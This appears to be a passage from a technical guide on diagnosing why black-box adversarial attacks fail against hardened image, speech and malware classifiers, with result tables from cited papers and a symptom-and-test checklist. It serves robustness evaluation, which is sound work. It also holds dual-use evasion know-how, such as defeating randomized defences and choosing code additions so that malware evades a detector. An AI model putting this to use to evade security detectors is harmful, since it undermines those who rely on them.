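A tester with access to the model can check for large margins by running a white-box attack, which uses the model's parameters and gradients. If this attack also fails on the same inputs, large margins are the most likely cause. Djilani and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on hardened ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robustness results. They used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their black-box attack was the Square Attack, with 1,000 queries per image, and their white-box attack was AutoAttack. The ConvNeXt models in the table are convolutional networks, and the Swin models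 are transformers.

| Hardened model | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success | Square as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 33% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 33% |

On the hardened ResNet-50, AutoAttack found no adversarial example for about 56% of the images. For roughly another 28%, it found one that the Square Attack had missed. About a third of the Square Attack's failures were therefore due to its search, and a tester who relied on that attack alone would have overestimated the model's robustness.

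The last column changes much less than the other two. On every model, the Square Attack found between 32% and 41% of what AutoAttack found, so its success rate fell mainly because fewer images had an adversarial example to find. The Square Attack doesn't use a substitute model, so its results can't be explained by Djilani and colleagues' suggestion that heavy data augmentation makes the target model's boundary unlike the substitute's.

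The paper gives two accounts of how well the attack did before hardening. According to its summary, success on ResNet-50 fell from 79.04% to 16.06%, but the main text associates the 79% with a budget of 16/255. The summary is more plausible because, in the original tests at 4/255, successful attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 averaged 652 queries, so a limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only a minority of them.

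Without access to the model, a tester can raise the perturbation budget and the query limit separately. If margins are the problem, a larger perturbation budget should help more than extra queries. For example, the success rate of TREMBA, a hybrid attack that searches a space learned from substitute models, rose on the hardened ResNet-50 from 3.6% at 4/255 to 9.5% at 8/255 and 32.7% at 16/255. Doubling the number of queries at 16/255 added only five percentage points.

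Hybrid attacks can also fail because the substitute is a poor match for the target. BASES, which combines several substitutes and adjusts their weights after each query, succeeded on 81.1% of images against the undefended ResNet-50 but only 1.3% against the hardened Swin-L. With hardened substitutes, its success rate rose to 12.6% on Swin-L, compared with 8.7% for the Square Attack, but fell to 17.9% on the undefended model. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of the hardened models resemble one another more than they resemble those of ordinary models. One of the new substitutes was a smaller Swin model hardened in the same way as the target, an advantage most attackers would not have. Still, a tester should try a hardened substitute before attributing a hybrid attack's failure to large margins.

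### Misleading gradients

Gradient masking makes a classifier look robust to attacks that follow its gradient, even though misclassified inputs lie nearby. For example, a model can be so confident that small changes to the input barely move its scores. The gradient is then almost zero and gives the attacker no useful direction. Random search can still make progress because it tries large changes and compares the results.

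Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking an MNIST classifier under l2 budgets after it had been adversarially trained under an l-infinity budget. Their white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and projects the result back into the budget. A restart runs PGD again from another random point. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries. The table shows the classifier's robust accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

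| Attack | l2 budget 2.0 | l2 budget 2.5 | l2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, the Square Attack left 2.4% robust accuracy after one run, while PGD left 36.0% after 100 restarts. PGD is a white-box attack and has all the information that the black-box Square Attack has and more, so a gap this large means that its gradients are misleading. PGD also improved steadily with more restarts, which is another sign of gradient masking because the result depends heavily on where PGD starts.

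The results for this type of model are quite different under the l-infinity norm. With a budget of 0.3, the best white-box attack left 88.13% robust accuracy, and the Square Attack, using 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, left 88.25%. Such close agreement between two very different methods is good evidence that the model is robust under that norm. A tester therefore can't infer from results under one norm whether masking affects the model under another.

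SignHunter's failure has a different cause. Its l2 version only tries changes that alter every pixel by the same amount, plus or minus ε/√d. For an MNIST image with d = 784 pixels and a budget of ε = 2.5, that amount is 0.089. The classifier had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so SignHunter was searching almost entirely where the model was robust. The 94.9% accuracy under its attack is probably close to the true robust accuracy within that search space, but it is weak evidence of robustness across the full l2 budget.

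Masking also explains the apparent success of logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) during training. On MNIST, a single run of PGD left 70.6% robust accuracy, and PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce that to 5.0%. One run of the Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, left 2.6%.

A tester who can't compute gradients can look for gradient masking by changing the step length in a gradient-estimation attack. If very short steps barely change the scores but longer ones let the attack succeed, the attack failed because the scores were nearly flat close to the input. Random search can also fail if the model rounds its scores so coarsely that most proposals leave them unchanged, so the tester should record how often a proposal changes the loss.

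### Randomly altered scores

Some defences leave the model unchanged and alter the scores it returns. For example, Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by a random number m at each query.

The scaling disrupts the comparison at the heart of random search. Suppose the attacker sees logits, and let G be the true gap between the top two. The attacker sees mG and keeps a candidate only if mG is below R, the lowest value seen so far. If m is equally likely to take any value between a and b, the probability of accepting the candidate is

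$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \frac{R/G - a}{b - a}$$

as long as R/G lies between a and b. R falls whenever the defence happens to draw a small m, even if the attacker has made no progress. Suppose the true gap stays at 1 for 1,000 queries and the attacker then finds a change that halves it. If m ranges from 0.5 to 10, R has typically fallen to about 0.51, and the attacker accepts the change with a probability of only 5.5%. If m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, the probability is about 0.25%. The search therefore rejects nearly every useful change it finds.

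This also explains why extra queries helped so little. In one test on CIFAR-10, with m between 0.5 and 1,000, the Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of images within 1,000 queries and 46.2% within 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine robustness, but a search stuck on a reading that was low by chance would produce the same plateau. The decision boundary hasn't moved, and on the ImageNet ResNet-50, doubling the perturbation budget to 0.1 raised the attack's success rate from 48.5% to 86.9%.

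Altered scores should hinder attacks that average many readings less than those that rely on single comparisons. The results mostly fit this. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with the same wide range for m, NES succeeded on 73.0% of images, the Square Attack on 43.1% and SignHunter on 17.9%. NES averages 30 random directions per step, though it needed about three times as many queries as the Square Attack on the undefended model. Bandits, which carries a gradient estimate from one step to the next, succeeded on only 1.6%. If a slow averaging attack outperforms the Square Attack, the tester should suspect altered scores.

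The simplest check is to submit the same input several times. If the scores differ, the tester can average repeated queries at each step. Dashtbani and colleagues tried averaging with the Square Attack on the same model, comparing their defence with one that adds a little random noise to the input. The table gives the attack's success rates.

| Queries averaged at each step | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise |
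|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 56.8% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 82.7% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 83.7% |

The last three rows come from a separate test with 1,000 images instead of 2,000, so the jump between 10 and 25 queries may partly reflect the different set-up. Even so, averaging let the attack succeed on about three quarters of the images at either setting. Too much averaging can also hurt, presumably because it leaves fewer steps. At 100 queries per step, a budget of 10,000 queries allows only 100 steps.

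Averaging is the only adapted attack on this defence that the paper reports, but a stronger test is possible. Every logit is multiplied by the same m, so the ratio of two gaps between logits doesn't depend on m. If the logits are 3, 2 and 0, the gap between the top two is one third of the gap between the first and the last. Multiplying by 4 gives 12, 8 and 0, and the ratio is still one third. A loss built from such ratios would remove the randomness without repeated queries, provided that the model returns at least three scores and doesn't round them too heavily. Until someone tests the defence against such a loss, its reported success rates are weak evidence of robustness.

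### Scores altered in a fixed way

Repeating a query doesn't always reveal that a defence has altered the scores. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts the logits so that the loss rises and falls in waves as the attacker approaches the decision boundary. The search gets stuck in a trough, but repeated queries don't expose the change because the same input always gets the same scores.

Dashtbani and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to AAA by letting it change direction. After ten steps without progress, it starts accepting changes that raise the loss, and after another ten without progress it switches back. This got it out of the troughs and raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the mean number of queries also rose, from 115 to 2,946.

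A label-only attack is a good general test for both defences, because neither is meant to change the predicted label. If a label-only attack succeeds where a score-based attack fails, the returned scores probably caused the failure. The best label-only attacks now need few enough queries to make this test practical.

### Randomness inside the model

A label-only attack is less useful when the randomness is inside the model, because labels near the decision boundary can change from query to query. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, built defences that use this kind of randomness in vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and combine information across patches using a mechanism called attention.

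They randomised this process by shuffling the position information of some patches, dropping some patches, or ignoring some of the numbers used to compute attention. The table gives results for ViT-small, a small transformer, on ImageNet.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Square Attack failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.40% | 1.2% |
| Dropping patches | 81.39% | 90.6% |
| Shuffling positions | 81.40% | 92.6% |
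| Randomising attention | 80.98% | 95.4% |
| Noise added to the input | 81.38% | 72.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 80.97% | 89.5% |

These effects are large and come with almost no loss of accuracy, but the test was short. The paper lists a limit of 100 iterations and an l-infinity budget of 0.03. Even the undefended result is surprising at those settings, because Krone and colleagues needed a median of 102 queries on a larger vision transformer at a budget of 0.05. An iteration in this test may therefore not be a single query.

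Averaging over many random versions of a model gives a usable estimate of its typical score, even if each version is non-linear. It worked well against input noise in the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. Gu and colleagues argue that averaging wouldn't help much because the model is highly non-linear, and that it would require too many queries, but they did not test this. Averaging does require more queries, but a tester who wants to know whether adversarial examples exist can use more of them than an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

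Randomness also makes success harder to define. If a randomised classifier mislabels a particular unaltered image 1% of the time, someone who submits that image 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. The tester should therefore submit the final image many times and report how often the classifier mislabels it, along with the same figure for the original.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

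An attack may fail on a vision transformer because transformers process images in fixed patches, and a search that suits a convolutional network may not suit them. The Square Attack shows little sign of this problem. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, it failed on 0.7% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 and 1.2% against ViT-small. On the hardened models that Djilani and colleagues tested, its success rates on ConvNeXt and Swin models of the same size differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

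Label-only attacks show a much larger difference. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) compared several of them on 100 ImageNet images, counting an attack as successful if it found an adversarial example within an l2 distance of 5. Sign-OPT, which estimates the sign of the slope in random directions, succeeded on 67% of images against ResNet-50 but only 11% against DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. An improved version, Sign-OPT+, had the same success rate against ResNet-50 but succeeded on 45% of images against DeiT-S. Much of the transformer's apparent robustness therefore came from a weakness in the original attack.

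Zhou and colleagues then restricted Sign-OPT+ to patterns that match the way transformers divide an image. Their attack, AdvViT+, applies the discrete cosine transform separately to each 16-by-16-pixel patch and changes only the lowest three frequencies in each direction. It also makes larger changes in patches with more contrast.

| Model | Type | Sign-OPT+ | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 67% | 58% |
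| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 82% | 75% |
| DeiT-T | Transformer | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 45% | 72% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 46% | 60% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 53% | 70% |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 34% | 34% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 31% | 50% |

The patch-wise search helped on five of the six transformers and hurt on both convolutional networks. With only 100 images, the drops of seven and nine points could be partly chance, but the gain of 27 points on DeiT-S is too large to be explained that way. When Zhou and colleagues removed the contrast weighting, the success rate on DeiT-S was 63%, which preserved most of the gain.

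They also varied the patch size on DeiT-T, whose own patches are 16 by 16 pixels. The median distance was 2.47 with 16-by-16 patches, 3.05 with 8-by-8 patches and 3.78 with 20-by-20 patches. They conclude that an attack works best when its patches match the model's. But patch size wasn't the only difference between these attacks. They kept three sixteenths of the frequencies in each direction at every size, which comes to 1.5 in an 8-pixel patch and 3.75 in a 20-pixel one, so the attack had to round. Patches of 20 pixels also don't divide a 224-pixel image evenly. A better test would keep the 16-pixel patches but shift the grid by eight pixels. If matching the model's patches matters, the shifted attack should do worse.

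The number of frequencies per patch also matters. With one or two in each direction, the attack found no adversarial example for some images. With three, it found one for every image, and adding more made the perturbations larger. Three frequencies in each direction give 5,292 dimensions over the whole image, about 3.5% of the full space, so some of the improvement may come from searching fewer dimensions. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their attack with one that searches a smooth space of the same size. Searching the lowest 42 frequencies in each direction across the whole image, which also gives 5,292 dimensions, would show how much the patches contribute.

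SurFree, another label-only attack, does not use patches, but it succeeded on 60% of images against DeiT-S and 51% against Swin-S, compared with 34% for AdvViT+ against Swin-S. A tester who suspects a mismatch between the attack and the architecture should therefore change the patches and the search method separately.

### Averages over different inputs

Query counts can also suggest the wrong cause. On Inception v3, the l2 Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries overall but 352 on the images that Bandits and SimBA also broke. The failure rates that Andriushchenko and colleagues report imply that all three attacks broke between 47.6% of images, if no two attacks failed on the same image, and 64.5%, which is SimBA's success rate. The Square Attack must then have averaged between about 1,900 and 2,800 queries on the other images it broke. These harder images account for most of the queries in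 its overall average.

The Square Attack's median query count also falls when only the images that all three attacks broke are counted, from 385 to 181 on Inception v3 and from 170 to 116 on ResNet-50.

With a defended model, the average can move in either direction. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with and without Random Logit Scaling.

| Range of m | Square Attack success | Mean queries per success |
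|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 261 |
| 0.5 to 10 | 34.4% | 1,820 |
| 0.5 to 1,000 | 21.6% | 39 |

Some attacks with the narrower range progressed slowly and succeeded late, which raised the mean. With the wider range, the search probably stalled almost at once and succeeded only on easy images.

A tester can compare a model before and after a defence by using the median number of queries over all inputs, counting each failure as more than the query limit. With the wider range of m, the attack failed on more than half the images, so the median is "more than 10,000".

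### A baseline without feedback

A tester should first check whether the classifier's scores are helping the attack, by comparing it with blind random sampling. Blind sampling draws independent perturbations from the same starting patterns and patches as the attack, and submits each one without using earlier results. If one draw succeeds with probability q, then at least one of n draws succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An attack that does no better than this with n queries is gaining nothing from the scores.

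The baseline also shows the most that a defence that changes only the scores could prevent. Such a defence can't stop successes like those of the Square Attack's starting stripes on the ImageNet VGG-16, because the attacker found them without using the scores. For a randomised model, the tester should also submit the unaltered image the same number of times. Running the attack on a similar undefended model also helps, since a mistake in the code can look exactly like robustness.

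| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The attack does no better than blind random sampling | Uninformative scores or a mistake in the code | Run the same code on an undefended model |
| Success rises with the perturbation budget but hardly with queries | Large margins | Run a white-box attack on the same inputs |
| Random search beats a white-box attack, or restarts keep helping | Gradient masking | Use longer steps, more restarts and a label-only attack |
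| The same input gets different scores | Random scores or a randomised model | Average repeated queries, and submit the final input many times |
| Scores repeat exactly, but only a label-only attack succeeds | Scores altered in a fixed way | Let the search accept a higher loss for a while |
| A hybrid attack fails but the Square Attack succeeds | Poorly matched substitute | Try a hardened substitute |
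| Success changes sharply with the shape or size of the patches | Poorly matched search space | Shift the patch grid, and try smooth patterns of equal dimension |
| Mean queries fall while failures rise | Averages over different inputs | Compare shared successes, or the median over all inputs |

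## What a feature extractor does to a perturbation

An attack can also fail on a fragile model because its perturbations never reach that model. A feature extractor in front of the model can shrink, enlarge or remove the attacker's changes.

### The chain rule

Let φ be the extractor, so that the model receives the features φ(x) instead of the raw input x. Let ℓ be the loss as a function of the features. The loss that the attacker observes is then L(x) = ℓ(φ(x)). The extractor's Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes of every feature with respect to every raw value, so a small raw change δ changes the features by about Jδ. If h is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the features, the chain rule gives

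$$g = J^{\top} h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta \cdot g = (J\delta)\cdot h$$

where g is the gradient with respect to the raw input. If Jδ is zero, the extractor removes the change, however sensitive the model is. If J enlarges δ, a raw change well within the perturbation budget can become a large change in the features. The gradient share s depends on g, so a search space that suits one extractor may not suit another, even with the same kind of model behind it.

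Even simple image preprocessing can have a large effect. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) put preprocessing steps in front of an ImageNet ResNet-18 and ran label-only attacks on the whole system. The table gives the mean l2 distance that HopSkipJump reached in untargeted attacks, both for an unaware attack that ignored the preprocessing and for an aware attack that made use of it.

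| Preprocessing | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, keeping the nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, with bilinear averaging | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21. The unaware attack spreads its random steps over all the pixels, so it searches about 21 times as many dimensions as it needs to. By the earlier query formula, the distance an attack can reach with a fixed number of queries grows with the square root of the dimension. Multiplying 3.6 by the square root of the dimension ratio, 4.57, gives a predicted distance of 16.5, which matches the measurement. The same calculation for cropping predicts 4.1, and the measured distance is 4.2.

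For every kind of resizing that Sitawarin and colleagues tested, the weakest attack that accounted for what the preprocessing discarded found untargeted adversarial examples closer to the original image than the strongest attack that did not.

### Extractors that keep almost everything

The short-time Fourier transform cuts a sound into short overlapping frames and represents each frame as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The magnitudes and phases together are enough to rebuild the sound.

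The Fourier transform of a frame preserves lengths and angles up to a fixed scale, so it doesn't protect the model by itself, but it changes which perturbations are compact. A change to one sample spreads evenly over all the frequencies of its frame, while a constant change across a frame goes almost entirely into the lowest frequencies. A square on a spectrogram corresponds to a short burst of sound in a narrow frequency range, which a search over blocks of samples would rarely produce.

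The transform is only nearly invertible because the overlap makes the frames depend on one another. If each frame shares half its samples with the next, the transform produces about twice as many numbers as there are samples, so the arrays that come from real sounds lie in a subspace with half the dimensions. An attacker who changes the numbers freely will usually get an array that no real sound would produce.

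### Extractors that discard information

Many speech systems use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). As Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, the extractor applies a Fourier transform to each frame, groups the frequencies into bands, takes logarithms, and applies a discrete cosine transform to the results. It keeps only some of the resulting coefficients.

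The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing. A frequency of f hertz corresponds to

$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

The paper mistakenly prints the intensity of the sound in place of f. Bands of equal width in mels are about five times as wide in hertz near 4,000 Hz as near 250 Hz. The model receives one number per band, so it can't detect energy moving between two frequencies that have equal weight in the same band.

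In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) worked out the derivatives for a simpler extractor that stops at the logarithm of the squared magnitude. The window that shapes each frame multiplies every sample by a fixed number, and the Fourier transform is a weighted sum, so their derivatives are constants. If X is the complex number for one frequency, the derivatives of |X|² with respect to the real and imaginary parts of X are twice those parts, and the derivative of the logarithm with respect to |X|² is 1/|X|². Multiplying the derivatives of each step gives the Jacobian.

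These derivatives show that a perturbation's effect depends on its phase relative to X and on how loud the input already is at that frequency. Suppose X = 1 and the attacker adds 0.001. The feature rises by about 0.002 if the addition is in phase with X, but by only 0.000001 if it is a quarter of a cycle out of phase. The logarithm also makes the feature more sensitive at quiet frequencies. Where X is 0.01, adding 0.001 in phase raises the feature by 0.19, about 95 times as much as where X is 1.

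A speech feature extractor can discard most of its input's dimensions. PyTorch's audio library has a function that reproduces the features of Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. By default, it computes 23 mel bands for each 25-millisecond frame and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds. One second of sound at 16,000 samples per second gives 98 full frames and 2,254 features. The Jacobian then has rank at most 2,254, so at least 85.9% of the raw input's dimensions have no first-order effect on the model.

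Since g = Jᵀh, the entire raw gradient lies in the remaining directions. A search confined to them has a gradient share of 1 and at most 2,254 dimensions instead of 16,000, so the query formula predicts that it needs about one-seventh as many queries. These directions vary with the sound because the magnitude and the logarithm are nonlinear, but a tester who has the extractor can compute them without querying the model.

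An attack can still use gradients when the feature extractor discards information. *Did you hear that?* (2018) described the spectrogram and MFCC steps as not differentiable and used a gradient-free search. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that worked directly on raw samples in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) explains that they had implemented the MFCC calculation in a differentiable form. The obstacle had been the software, although the logarithm has no finite slope at complete silence.

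An approximate Jacobian can still be too crude to guide an attack. *WaveGuard* (2021) studied a defence that extracts mel features and then rebuilds a waveform from them. A common shortcut for attacking such a defence is to compute the gradient as if the whole transformation left the input unchanged. The shortcut failed here, probably because the defence has to estimate the missing phases, which can make individual samples of the rebuilt waveform very different from those of the original.

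### When a uniform patch stops helping

In images, a uniform patch survives the averaging of neighbouring pixels. Pre-emphasis, a traditional first step in speech processing, does almost the opposite. It subtracts most of the previous sample from each sample:

$$y_n = x_n - 0.97\,x_{n-1}$$

In this hypothetical example, an attacker changes every sample in a long block by +ε or −ε. The table gives the calculated typical change inside the block after pre-emphasis, and after replacing each sample with the average of three neighbours.

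| Pattern of changes | After pre-emphasis | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| The same sign throughout | 0.03ε | ε |
| Independent random signs | 1.39ε | 0.58ε |
| Alternating signs | 1.97ε | 0.33ε |

Equal signs give ε − 0.97ε = 0.03ε, while alternating signs turn the subtraction into an addition and give 1.97ε. The order of the three patterns reverses, and the alternating pattern ends up 66 times as large as the constant one.

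A constant block still produces large changes at its edges. The change is the full ε at the first sample, because the sample before it is unchanged, and −0.97ε just after the last sample. For a block of 100 samples, these two positions contain about 96% of the squared length of what remains. Making the block longer adds almost nothing, whereas enlarging a patch in an image usually lets it affect more of the filters that average neighbouring pixels.

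The chain rule gives the same result from the model's side. If h is the gradient with respect to the filtered samples, the raw gradient is

$$g_n = h_n - 0.97\,h_{n+1}$$

Suppose the entries of h are independent and have equal variance. Neighbouring entries of g then have a correlation of about −0.5, so their effects largely cancel when a block's perturbations all have the same sign. For a block of 100 samples, the typical slope in that direction is about a tenth of the slope with random signs.

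The outcome also depends on the model. If h were constant over the block, g would be constant too, at 0.03h. A uniform block would still be the best pattern, but it would need to be 33 times as large to have the same effect as without pre-emphasis. Homogeneity helps when neighbouring entries of g agree, and an extractor can remove that agreement even if the gradients with respect to the features are smooth.

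Pre-emphasis affects different frequencies by different amounts. According to the formula in López-Espejo, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *On Speech Pre-emphasis as a Simple and Inexpensive Method to Boost Speech Enhancement*, it multiplies a wave of frequency f by

$$|H(f)| = \sqrt{1 + 0.97^2 - 2(0.97)\cos(2\pi f/f_s)}$$

where f_s is the number of samples per second. The factor rises from 0.03 at zero frequency to 1.97 at the highest frequency. With 16,000 samples per second, it shrinks waves below about 2,700 Hz and enlarges those above.

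This doesn't carry over directly to a model that reads logarithms of spectra. Pre-emphasis multiplies the speech and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, and the logarithm turns that factor into a constant added to the feature. How much the perturbation changes the feature therefore depends on its size relative to the speech at that frequency. But López-Espejo and colleagues note that speech has more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so a perturbation of a given size usually changes the logarithm more at high frequencies. Rapidly changing perturbations can therefore still affect speech features more than slowly changing ones, though for a different reason.

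Subtracting each frame's average weakens constant blocks even more. The PyTorch function and Lhotse, a library for preparing speech data, both include this step in their Kaldi-style processing. It completely removes a constant block from any frame the block fully covers.

### Thresholds, counts and flags

A discrete extractor can make the loss flat around an input. Suppose a feature is 1 if the average of 100 raw values exceeds 0.50 and 0 otherwise, and the average is 0.30. An attacker who estimates the gradient by changing each value by at most 0.01 can't raise the average above 0.31. The feature stays at 0 and the scores don't change, so the estimated slope is zero in every direction.

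Larger steps can still work. If an attacker adds the same random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to all 100 values, the average crosses the threshold 30% of the time, which means 3.3 queries per crossing on average. Changing each value by 0.5 with an independent random sign succeeds less than once in ten thousand tries, because most of the changes cancel. Here the extractor computes an average before applying the threshold, so changing every value equally again works best. If the budget limits each value's change to 0.2, no attack can cross the threshold.

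The number of queries needed also depends on whether each feature affects the score separately. Suppose there are five such features, each computed from its own group of 100 values. If each crossing lowers the loss, a random search that shifts one randomly chosen group at a time can get all five to cross in about 38 queries on average. If the score changes only after all five have crossed, a search that shifts all the groups independently in every query needs about 410.

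Rounding hides less from an attacker when an input has many values. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 0.067 apart. A change of 0.001 moves a typical value across a threshold only 1.5% of the time, but the same change to all 150,528 values of a colour image would still cause about 2,260 crossings, so the attacker gets a noisy signal instead of none. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested a similar rounding of sound samples as one of their defences in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, reasoning that adversarial changes are usually small.

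Rounding can also help an attacker who knows where the thresholds are, because a tiny change that moves a value across a threshold changes the feature by 0.067. This may be why the preprocessing-aware attack of Sitawarin and colleagues reached a shorter distance with 4-bit rounding (3.1) than with no preprocessing (3.6), although coarser images may also be easier to misclassify.

Counts change only in whole-number steps, and present-or-absent flags can only switch between two values. Attacks that compute continuous changes to such features must round them at the end, and the rounding can undo the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found that the C&W attack on an undefended malware detector succeeded on 49.45% of samples with an existing rounding method and on 100% with a better one.

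### Changing the raw input or the features

An attacker who changes the raw input always has a real object to submit, but the extractor may discard the changes. Changing the features directly lets the attacker control what the model receives, but the changes may not be realisable, meaning that no valid raw input produces the resulting features.

This problem appeared in early work on speech. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) describes an attack that produced adversarial spectrograms but no adversarial sound. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017) points out that rebuilding a sound from lossy features adds an unintended change to the waveform. The smallest successful change to the features therefore may not produce the smallest change in the sound.

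Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this difficulty in general terms. They call the set of raw objects, such as programs or recordings, the problem space, and they call finding an object with the desired features the inverse feature-mapping problem. If the extractor is differentiable, the attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient back to the raw input. If it is neither differentiable nor invertible, as is typical for software, the attacker has to search among the changes that can be made to the object.

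The attacker's object must also satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- The attacker must be able to make the change automatically. In a program, for example, this may mean adding code but not removing any.
- The object must keep its relevant meaning or function, which the attacker can check only with a chosen set of tests.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive processing that doesn't involve machine learning, such as noise filters or tools that delete unused code.

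In the extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the last constraint with the absence of artifacts.

Meeting these constraints often changes features that the attacker didn't mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as η. If z is the original object, x its features, δ the intended change and T the modification the attacker makes, then

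$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose a detector gives a malicious program a score of 1.0 and flags any program that scores above zero. Adding library A lowers the score by 1.5, but the library also needs a new permission, which raises the score by 0.8. The final score is 0.3, so the detector still flags the program. Library B lowers the score by only 1.2 but needs nothing else, so the final score is −0.2 and the program evades detection. An attack that considered only the intended features would wrongly choose library A.

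Side effects can also help an attack, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. An attacker can allow for them by pushing the features well past the decision boundary, so that small side effects can't undo the result. A query-based attack on the raw object accounts for them automatically, because the extractor processes the finished object before the model scores it.

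Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for an attack to exist. Let Ω be the set of constraints on feature changes that follow from the limits on the raw object. An adversarial object can exist only if some change that satisfies Ω makes the model misclassify the features. That condition isn't sufficient, because there may be no object that produces that change. An attack is certain to exist if, in addition, for every change allowed by Ω, some valid modification of the object produces exactly that change.

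The second condition is stronger than an attacker needs, since one successful change that a valid object can produce is enough. The condition holds for ordinary images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently, but rarely for programs. As a corollary, if an attacker can set only some of the features exactly, a search over those features will produce only realisable changes. The search may still fail, because changing those features alone may not produce an adversarial example, even if other changes to the object would.

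Under the first condition, a tester doesn't need to search the raw objects if no permitted change to the features fools the model. This is valid only if Ω includes every feature change that a valid object could produce. A limit on the number of changed features, for example, can exclude real attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector that had been hardened to force attackers to change more features, and every program their tool managed to build evaded it. They conclude that counting changed features overestimates the detector's robustness.

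A realisable perturbation must also preserve the object's usefulness to the attacker. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that existing attacks that alter real network traffic included no check that the traffic remained malicious. If the traffic was no longer malicious, the detector might have been right to label it benign.

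### What a tester should establish first

A tester should first find out whether the system accepts raw inputs or features. Every raw input passes through the extractor, but a search over features can produce combinations that no raw input has. Other processing may also come before the extractor. The speech systems that Abdullah and colleagues describe first select the parts of a recording that contain speech and remove high frequencies, which could eliminate the alternating pattern that pre-emphasis would otherwise amplify.

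A tester can learn what the extractor discards by comparing the scores for pairs of inputs. Reversing the sign of every sample in a recording changes the waveform greatly but leaves the magnitude of each frequency the same. If the scores don't change, the result is consistent with an extractor that ignores phase. Adding a constant to every sample tests whether the extractor removes the average. The tester can then leave out changes that don't affect the scores, which would waste queries.

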